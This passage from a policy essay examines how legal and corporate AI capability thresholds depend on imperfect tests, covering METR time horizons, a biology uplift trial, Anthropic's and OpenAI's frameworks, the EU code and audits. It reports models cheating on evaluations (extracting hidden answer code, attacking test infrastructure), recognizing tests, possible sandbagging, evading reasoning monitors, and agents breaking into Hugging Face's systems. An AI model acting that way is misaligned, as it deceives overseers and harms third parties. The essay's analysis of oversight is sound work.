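| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 | none given | yes | unknown | unknown |

Only Opus 4.5, released in 2025, is clearly on one side of the limit. For each of the 2026 models, the limit falls inside the interval, so the outcome depends on whether the law resolves uncertainty in favor of the developer or the public.

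GPT-5.6 Sol presents a different problem, because METR got three different figures from the same test runs depending on how it counted cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which may understate the ability of a model that could also have done the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, and excluding them left METR without data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

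A regulator would have to choose one of these rules before the test, because choosing afterwards would amount to deciding whether the law covers the model. The right choice may also depend on the law's purpose. If legislators are worried about hacking, a model that breaks into the files of its own test has shown some of the ability they fear.

### Too few long tasks

The intervals are wide mainly because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Of the 31 that take at least eight hours, METR had timed people on five and estimated the times for the rest. Lee explains that the method needs some tasks a model can do and some it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set, which left little evidence of where its ability ended.

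Researchers call this saturation. If *b* is 1 in the fitted curve, a model with a 64-hour horizon has an 80 percent chance of completing a 16-hour task, and one with a 160-hour horizon has a 91 percent chance. Given five such tasks, the weaker model would complete all of them 33 percent of the time and the stronger one 62 percent of the time. A perfect score would therefore be weak evidence of which model was tested. METR accordingly warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

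GPT-5 attempted each task six times. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Six attempts at one task therefore provide much less information about its ability than single attempts at six different tasks.

Saturation is less of a problem for enforcing a fixed limit than for charting progress. Someone plotting a trend needs ever longer tasks, but a regulator enforcing a hypothetical 16-hour limit mainly needs plenty of tasks around 16 hours long, and doesn't need to know whether a model's horizon is 100 hours or 1,000. However, METR's current set runs short of tasks at almost exactly that length.

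METR published newer results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. In another, models were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

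Open-ended tasks are closer to real research, but they need human judges, who can disagree. A developer facing expensive duties would have more grounds to dispute the judges' scores than scores from a program. METR has made its tasks more realistic partly by giving up the automatic scoring that made its earlier results easy to check.

### How far the reading depends on the ruler

Changing the set of tasks can also move a model across a limit. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes. Under a three-hour limit, GPT-5 would have been exempt in December and covered in February. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent.

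These changes shifted models' results by different proportions. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models measured on both sets and found that a doubling on the old set corresponded to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new one. That figure is uncertain with only seven models, and Costa calculates that detecting a 10 percent distortion would take about 31. A regulator who updates the test without such a comparison may change the legal limit without knowing by how much.

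The human times are another weak point. METR averages only the successful attempts and treats the result as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the data and found that a systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 16 hours could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, so METR's data are better evidence of the pace of progress than of a particular model's horizon, which is what a legal limit depends on.

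Equal proportional increases in METR's time horizon may not be equally hard for models to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Legislators who set a limit by extending the early trend could badly misjudge when models would reach it.

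### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike much of what people do at work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too contrived, and the people timed on them too few and too unrepresentative, for the results to tell us much about automation. METR reports that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

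Figures from inside AI companies support part of this criticism. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. That suggests a 50 percent horizon of two or three hours on this kind of work, when METR's tasks could no longer set a firm upper limit for the best models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

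Naam puts the 80 percent horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold speedup would still leave a three- or fourfold difference.

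METR's readings may not be too high for every legal purpose. A hacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked and can try again if it hasn't, so attacking a computer system may be more like METR's tasks than choosing a research direction is. A limit meant to catch dangerous hacking tools would need tests built around hacking, because a limit based on a general figure for "AI ability" could be too strict for one danger and too lax for another.

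### The biology trial

In biology, the worry is that AI could help people with little training make a dangerous organism. Tests of a model's knowledge cannot show whether it could, because a beginner with good written advice may still contaminate a sample or misread a result. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial that measured what 153 novices could do in a laboratory. One group could use AI models, and the comparison group had only the internet.

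In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the comparison group. The groups were about equal in size, so this was roughly four people against five. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate. A rough calculation from these counts gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the comparison group's, so AI might have cut the chance of finishing by four fifths or nearly tripled it.

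The researchers got a more informative estimate by combining the results of the individual tasks. AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If a law prohibited models that more than double a novice's chance of success at such a task, the trial could not show whether the tested models broke it, because 2 lies inside the interval. If the law set the limit at a threefold increase, the models would probably have passed.

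Even that answer would apply only to single tasks. If a project had three independent steps and AI made each one 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would be 2.7 times as likely to succeed. The trial found no sign of such an increase over the full sequence, but about nine people in total finished it, so the trial could easily have missed one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6 percent, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had.

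The trial used models from mid-2025, so its result does not establish whether later models are safe or dangerous. METR's time-horizon estimates for software tasks rose from under 4 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, to at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview tested the following March. Nobody can convert those estimates into extra success in the laboratory, but they suggest how quickly a trial that takes months to run and analyse can go out of date. The result is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who might gain more from AI because they can spot its mistakes, or less because they already know what it would tell them.

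The trial's method can produce a limit in meaningful units, such as "no more than doubles a novice's success". Repeating the trial before every release would be slow and expensive. A regulator could instead run a large version once a year on the strongest models and use cheaper tests in between, checking occasionally that those tests still predict laboratory results.

### Weak preparation and models that recognize tests

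A model may fail a test only because it had poor instructions, unsuitable tools or too little computing power. METR saw a mild case of this when it ran the same tasks on the same models with two scaffolds. o3's estimated time horizon was 94 minutes with one and 78 with the other, so the choice of scaffold would decide whether it exceeded a 90-minute limit. The difference almost vanished on the newer set of tasks. METR tries to avoid the problem by first adjusting the scaffold on a small practice set, and it checks afterwards whether the model had enough computing power.

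Costa notes that tests with a fixed budget can understate what some models can do and even change their ranking. This matters for a law because the developer, who knows the model best, may have a financial interest in a low score. A success proves that the model can do something under some conditions, but a model that fails might succeed with a different tester. Participants in the biology trial who were unused to AI models might likewise have got more help from them with practice.

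Errors are harder to correct when the model itself may be causing them. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in use, or deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the environment it was being evaluated in. By November, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes that finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, along with a finding that the newer model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. He worried that sandbagging might have affected the biology results, some of which had slipped slightly, though he had no direct evidence.

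More testing does not remove this error, because every extra trial is also a test. METR's intervals do not account for it either, since they reflect chance variation among tasks and attempts. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly. It said it could become more worried if later models seemed much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

### The case for coarse limits

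Regulators don't always need a precise measurement. In late 2025 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at between 75 and 350 minutes, but still judged the model a low-risk step beyond earlier ones because the whole range was far below the level that would have worried it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, whose measurements were much worse, METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research.

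Fast progress also makes some errors less important. If horizons double every four months, misjudging a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 shifts the estimated date when models will reach the limit by about five months. A government that wants safeguards ready before a dangerous ability arrives can allow for this error by setting the limit a few doublings below the dangerous level.

A precautionary version of the 16-hour law would cover a model unless its whole interval lay below the limit. Opus 4.5 would be exempt and the 2026 models in the table would be covered, whichever way METR scored the cheating. This rule would give developers a reason to pay for better tests, because a narrower interval could free a model from the duties. If the law instead covered a model only when its whole interval lay above the limit, developers would benefit from noisier tests.

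Under the precautionary rule, the duties would also apply to some harmless models, which is easier to accept if the duties are things like better security and closer monitoring than if they amount to a ban. The rule also protects only against errors that the interval includes. If a model fails tests on purpose, its whole interval may be well below the limit. METR's judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol may have been sensible, but it rested on experts weighing several kinds of evidence. A law can require that sort of judgement, but then the number in the statute no longer decides the case.

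### What better measurement would need

More funding would reduce some of these weaknesses. Suppose a regulator used only 16-hour tasks to test whether a model's horizon was above 16 hours. A model with a true horizon of 32 hours would complete about two thirds of them if *b* is 1. Distinguishing that success rate from the one half expected at a 16-hour horizon, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detection, takes roughly 50 separate tasks. Timing three people on each would need about 2,400 hours of skilled work, a little over a year for one person. That is a modest expense for a government. A test of this size would not settle cases very close to the limit, but it would be much better than a test with five tasks.

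The rule would have to specify the version of the tasks, the success rate, the scaffold, the computing budget and how cheating is treated. Each new version of the tasks would need a trial run on models already measured with the old one. It would also help to have a second organisation measure the same thing, since 73 percent of the quantitative results in Costa's sample came from METR's programme. Those 52 results rely on one set of tasks and one procedure, so they could all share the same mistake.

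Funding more test tasks won't stop models from recognizing tests or deliberately failing them. METR says determining whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release does not provide. The access outsiders do get comes with conditions. OpenAI could legally have blocked METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on confidential information, though METR says the company's review did not change its conclusions.

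METR had more access when it spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had set its threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. METR's best guess was that progress had roughly doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The growth in benchmark scores alone was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Both ranges include the twofold threshold. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that share, so outsiders have to take it largely on trust.

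*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent auditors with secure access to models, training records and staff. It defines four levels of assurance for these audits. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. According to the paper, the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and it calls for research and pilot audits to make them so.

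## Capability thresholds in developers' frameworks and the EU code of practice

Several AI developers have set capability thresholds through if-then commitments, which require the developer to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated capability. For example, a developer might promise that once a model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, it will release the model only with filters that block such help. It might also promise to protect the model's weights, the parameters needed to run a copy, from theft. Because the commitment depends on a capability and not a date, the developer doesn't have to predict when a model will reach the threshold. It does have to detect when one has, which is hard because capability tests have weaknesses.

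Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. California and New York now require large developers to publish such a framework, so the thresholds companies choose for themselves have begun to matter in law.

### Anthropic's promise to define the next level in time

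In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Claude 2, its best model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it completed half of a set of tasks testing for early signs of self-replication. Anthropic would then have to make the model's weights hard for criminals to steal, and could not release the model until thorough red-teaming had found no risk of catastrophe.

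Unlike biosafety levels, which cover existing organisms, ASL-4 and above covered models that nobody had built, and Anthropic expected any detailed definition of them to become outdated. It therefore promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model, the tests for ASL-5 before it trained an ASL-4 model, and so on. It also promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards could not keep up with its models' capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, calls this pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

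Under these promises, Anthropic could delay writing the next limit, but it could not train past the current level until it had written the tests for the next one. Under the Coast Guard's reserved ballast water standard, by contrast, ships could carry on as before as long as nobody wrote the stricter limit.

### How the levels changed

The first commitments Anthropic had trouble keeping were about measurement. Its original policy required a buffer, meaning that tests had to give warning early enough that a model scaled up sixfold would still be below the dangerous level. The company's page of policy updates (Anthropic 2026) includes an October 2024 admission that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer and could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and, in other tests, had not used some basic techniques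 for drawing out a model's abilities.

That month Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure and doubled the longest interval between full rounds of testing to six months, because the three-month interval had led to rushed work. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance. Instead, its staff would have to use the best tests available at the time to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold.

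On 31 March 2025, less than two months before it first switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4 tests. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the promise added needless complexity because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. Anthropic committed to reconsidering its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The same update added some thresholds beyond ASL-3, but Williams and Freund note that Anthropic never clearly defined the safeguards for ASL-4.

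| Threshold or promise | Earlier form | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Early self-replication | led to ASL-3 safeguards | led only to further tests from October 2024 |
| Tests for ASL-4 | due before training an ASL-3 model | promise dropped in March 2025 |
| AI able to do an entry-level researcher's job | required a written case that Anthropic had controlled the risks | removed in February 2026 |
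| AI that doubles the pace of AI progress | a separate, higher threshold | the only AI research threshold from February 2026, reworded in April and July |
| AI that helps experts make novel biological or chemical weapons | significant help to a capable team | from May 2026, able to replace a scarce world-class specialist |

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level researcher threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later it removed the threshold, but kept sabotage as a separate risk to cover in regular reports.

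The remaining threshold, for AI research, is even harder to measure. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), a model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. If a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the speed, one year would bring two years of progress, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

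Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, and the tools brought it back up to ninefold. AI would have doubled the speed of progress, because two years of threefold progress make ninefold (3 × 3 = 9). Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, since overall progress had not accelerated and might continue at the same rate. That is defensible for a threshold meant to catch runaway progress. But the result depends heavily on a definition that Anthropic settled only as its models approached the threshold, and the company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

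### The end of the pause pledge

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the results did not show that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time slower laboratory studies finished. Anthropic had responded by applying the safeguards whenever it was unsure. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and competitors to act, but its uncertainty about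 whether a model had crossed one made that argument weak.

Anthropic also thought it might be unable to meet the higher levels without help, though it had managed the ASL-3 safeguards alone at reasonable cost. It cited the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to meet it easily, but said this would undermine the policy's purpose.

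Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other developers do, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. The D.C. Circuit had similarly worried that the 1975 exhaust limits would punish Ford for being ahead.

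Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument about its own risks, it will wait until its precautions are at least as good as theirs.

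Both promises depend on knowing what competitors are doing. Companies keep their unreleased models secret, and Anthropic accepts that it will often lack this information. When it is unsure about competitors, its promise to delay does not apply, whereas uncertainty about a model's abilities had previously been a reason to add safeguards. A clarification in April confirmed that Anthropic may still choose to pause in other circumstances, but did not require it to.

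The change angered people who had believed the pledge. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic had broken promises many people relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund also expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and fear that other companies will copy the weaker pledge without the new reporting that came with it. A real pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously, which a report admitting high risk does not do.

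Williams and Freund nevertheless viewed the new policy fairly favourably. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, and the pledge had always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, but from 2024 it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards was about to pass a threshold. Williams and Freund think it better to admit such limits than to leave in place a promise the company would not keep. Their argument is a better defence of the new policy than of the old one, because Anthropic had advertised the pledge much more prominently than the exception.

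A pledge that might force a company to stop work when a model crosses a threshold can also distort the measurement it depends on, because managers have a reason to conclude that the model has not crossed it. Removing the penalty makes it easier for them to answer honestly, but their answer then has less effect on what the company does.

Much now depends on the Risk Reports that Anthropic must publish every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it considers its models and why it went ahead with them. Version 3.0 requires outside review only if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and leaves out important information. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request a review in other cases and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic still decides whether a model has passed the threshold.

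### OpenAI and a capability it could not rule out

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, has two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out two ways for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The definition gives no number for "many", so a test score alone cannot determine whether a model has reached Critical.

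On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. Without waiting for proof, the company began moving work on Astra into more isolated environments, tightened protection of the model's weights and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. Automated systems monitored Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it worked as an agent, including during training.

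OpenAI made the formal designation 25 days later, in its *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-defended operating system. Working attacks like these are much stronger evidence than a high score because they are examples of what the threshold describes.

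The rule implied by OpenAI's actions has three steps:

1. If the evidence rules out the dangerous capability, the existing safeguards are enough.
2. If the evidence cannot rule it out, the stricter safeguards apply at once, and testing continues under them.
3. If later evidence settles the question, the developer keeps the safeguards or removes them accordingly.

This is like the precautionary version of the hypothetical 16-hour law, but it uses expert judgement instead of a confidence interval. OpenAI had earlier gone further by planning and testing as though each new model could reach the High level.

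"Cannot rule out" still needs a limit, because nobody can reduce the chance of a hidden ability to zero. Suppose unnecessary safeguards would cost $100 million, while releasing a dangerous model without them would do $10 billion of damage. If the safeguards would prevent that damage, they are worth the money once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds

$100 million ÷ $10 billion = 1 percent

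OpenAI gave no such probability in its announcement. Another developer with the same test results could say it had ruled the capability out, and an outsider would have no figure to contradict it with.

### What the precaution cost

Some of the delay came from a separate incident. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After this incident and early evidence about Astra, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI did not restart its largest planned run until 28 August, and many other Astra workloads were still waiting for secure environments in mid-August.

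The monitoring also needs a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimated at about 20 percent of the computing it monitors. With a fixed supply of chips, that leaves about 83 percent (100 ÷ 120) for the original work. OpenAI expected people to investigate serious alerts within 30 minutes and to pause the activity if they could not conclusively determine that the alert was false. This applies the same precautionary rule on a much smaller scale.

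OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. At first, only a small group of testers would have access to Astra for advanced security work. A programme called Daybreak Blue would later extend access to more people who defend computer systems. Restricting access keeps a dangerous tool from attackers, but it also temporarily prevents most defenders from using it to find and repair the flaws that attackers could exploit.

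Safeguards reserved for OpenAI's Critical threshold would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because Astra was not involved and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. OpenAI has since required its new monitoring for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools. Using an existing model as the reference point avoids describing a future ability in the abstract, but someone must still judge whether a new model is at least as capable.

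### Tiers and forecasts in the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a version of the promise that Anthropic abandoned in 2025. The Commission published the code in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but providers that sign can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk, which the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is meant to identify.

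For each systemic risk, a signatory normally defines risk tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The signatory can use other criteria where tiers do not suit the risk. It must leave a safety margin for uncertainty in its tests and safeguards, and may go ahead with a model only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable.

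Signatories must also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, such as a 30 percent chance by next June and 80 percent by the following June, and must explain their assumptions. The forecast provides a date by which the next safeguards should be ready, which an if-then commitment lacks. Officials can also compare the forecasts with what happened to see whether a company is regularly surprised by its own models.

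Forecasts would have to be updated often to be useful. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and about seven months later, on 1 September, it designated Astra as Critical. If a company forecast only once a year, its models could have gone from High to Critical between two forecasts.

The code largely lets each signatory decide what its tiers contain. Two companies with equally capable models could define the next tier for biological weapons so differently that only one of them reached it. The code requires tiers to be measurable, but important abilities may still be hard to measure, and the requirement may lead companies to choose abilities that are easy to test. CSIS notes that the EU covers societal risks such as large-scale manipulation, for which clear tiers would be especially hard to write.

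A company cannot rewrite the EU code of practice as easily as its own policy. Anthropic's directors can change the Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so dropping the pause pledge did not release it from those duties.

### Safety cases and independent audits

Developers and legislators can also impose duties that do not depend on measuring a system's capabilities, much as American water suppliers must treat their water but need not count parasites at the tap. For example, they can require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long written safety cases.

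Anthropic now recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that a given harm will not become significantly more likely, because it found lists of required controls too rigid for future models. The argument can change as models improve. A developer might first show that a model is too weak to carry out serious sabotage unnoticed. Once that is no longer true, the developer would have to rely on restricted access, monitoring and evidence about how the model tends to behave. If AI systems do much of the safety research themselves, the developer must also consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

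OpenAI's reasons for releasing Astra have a similar structure. OpenAI identified two ways in which the model could cause severe harm, through malicious users or through its own unauthorised actions, and offered evidence on each. For malicious users, it reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but 8.5 percent still succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance, someone who tried eight times would get past the refusals about half the time:

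1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51

OpenAI has further defences for such cases, including separate classifiers and account monitoring. It concluded that all of them together "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but this is a judgement that the percentages cannot establish.

To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left them a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. By the 3/n rule, 100 tests without an attempt would still be compatible with a true rate as high as about 3 percent. The result is also weaker evidence about real use if Astra recognised the trap.

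With a safety case, the difficult judgement is therefore whether the argument is good enough, rather than whether the model has crossed the threshold. A developer that judges this itself has at least as much discretion as before. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good assessment, and thinks that third parties would ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

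CSIS reports that Illinois's S.B. 315 requires third-party evaluation of frontier developers. Legislators in California and New York removed a similar requirement from their bills before they became law, so developers there only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. The Illinois audits are to take place every year from 2028, regardless of what models can do by then, so a dispute over test results cannot postpone their start.

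Developers may still influence what auditors find. If auditors only check whether a company followed its own framework, a company with weak thresholds can pass easily. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own criteria and to compare each company with industry best practice as well as with its own policies. They would also prevent companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor and require auditors to disclose financial ties. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

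A yearly audit can also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents. An auditor who had approved OpenAI's security in June 2026 would have done so before the Hugging Face break-in and before the company knew what Astra could do. The delay until 2028 gives Illinois time to find and train auditors, but auditors are scarce, and the most thorough kinds of audit still need research that the delay does not fund.

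## Proposals to start AI rules when compliance can be automated

Illinois's audits will depend on experts who are scarce and expensive. A legislature could pass a strict rule now and have it start once AI systems can do much of the experts' work. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, call this an automatability trigger. Cullen O'Keefe directs research at the Institute for Law & AI, and Kevin Frazier runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas. They describe themselves as generally on opposite sides of the debate over regulating AI. The trigger is a compromise in which people who want rules agree to wait, and people who fear premature rules agree now to a condition under which the rules will start.

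The proposal relies on a forecast that AI will make compliance much cheaper. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some types of system. Much of the work of complying is compiling and filing information, which AI systems already do fairly well. Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, expects the cost of compliance to fall close to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier expect more of the cost to remain, because software can't guard a data centre, replace tests that require human testers or shorten a six-month waiting period. They also point out that a forecast of cheap compliance doesn't help a firm that has to comply before the tools exist.

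### The sample bill

O'Keefe and Frazier illustrate the trigger with a bill that would fine anyone who exports a model's weights without authorisation, if the model meets two tests:

- The computing used to train it cost more than $10 million at market rates.
- It gives a person without advanced training in synthetic biology a 50 percent better chance of engineering a pathogen, or cuts the cost of doing so by 50 percent, compared with the same person using only the internet.

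The bill would start one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated tool existed that met these conditions:

- It can tell whether the bill covers a model.
- It wrongly flags at most 1 percent of the models outside the bill (false positives) and wrongly clears at most 1 percent of those inside it (false negatives).
- Every firm subject to the bill can use it on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per evaluation.
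- It produces a summary of its analysis that people can easily review.

All the figures are illustrative. O'Keefe and Frazier put them in brackets, as drafters do with numbers still to be decided, and O'Keefe later used the $10,000 figure in an interview "just to make up numbers". They also do not present the text as ready to enact. But any legislature that used the idea would have to choose figures, and most of the difficulties below would remain if the figures were different.

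The $10 million test would cover models fairly far below the top of the market. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip running at half its top speed, $10 million buys about 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly less than the EU's threshold for the largest models. The 50 percent test is ambiguous. If 2 percent of novices would succeed with the internet alone, a 50 percent increase could mean that 3 percent succeed with the model, or that 52 percent do. Under the first reading, the test would cover a model that helps one more novice in a hundred succeed, while under the second, the model would have to help 50 more.

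The clause does have a strength that most deferred thresholds lack. The bill cannot take effect until someone has a working test for the ability it restricts, so the Secretary would have to settle how to measure that ability first. The Coast Guard's reviewers skipped the question of measurement, and California's legislators set dates without funding work to answer it.

### What the trigger is meant to achieve

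O'Keefe and Frazier's main aim is to avoid regulating too early. Firms could develop AI without the rule until compliance became cheap. The trigger would also cap the cost of testing for every firm, whereas compute thresholds protect small firms only by exempting them. In the interview, O'Keefe supposed that evaluating a model might now cost about $1 million. That would add 10 percent to a $10 million training bill, while a $10,000 evaluation would add 0.1 percent.

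This cap covers only the cost of finding out whether the law applies. A firm whose model turned out to be dangerous would still have to obtain authorisation, protect the weights and perhaps give up a planned release, which could cost far more. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, made a similar point in the interview, published as Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?*. He said that big companies can easily afford the paperwork and may object to what a rule makes them do. O'Keefe welcomed this, because removing the administrative cost would let people argue about whether the rule itself was worthwhile.

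Another claimed benefit is that the pending law would create a market for testing tools, because companies would know that a tool meeting the conditions would immediately have customers who needed it.

### Verifying a 1 percent error rate

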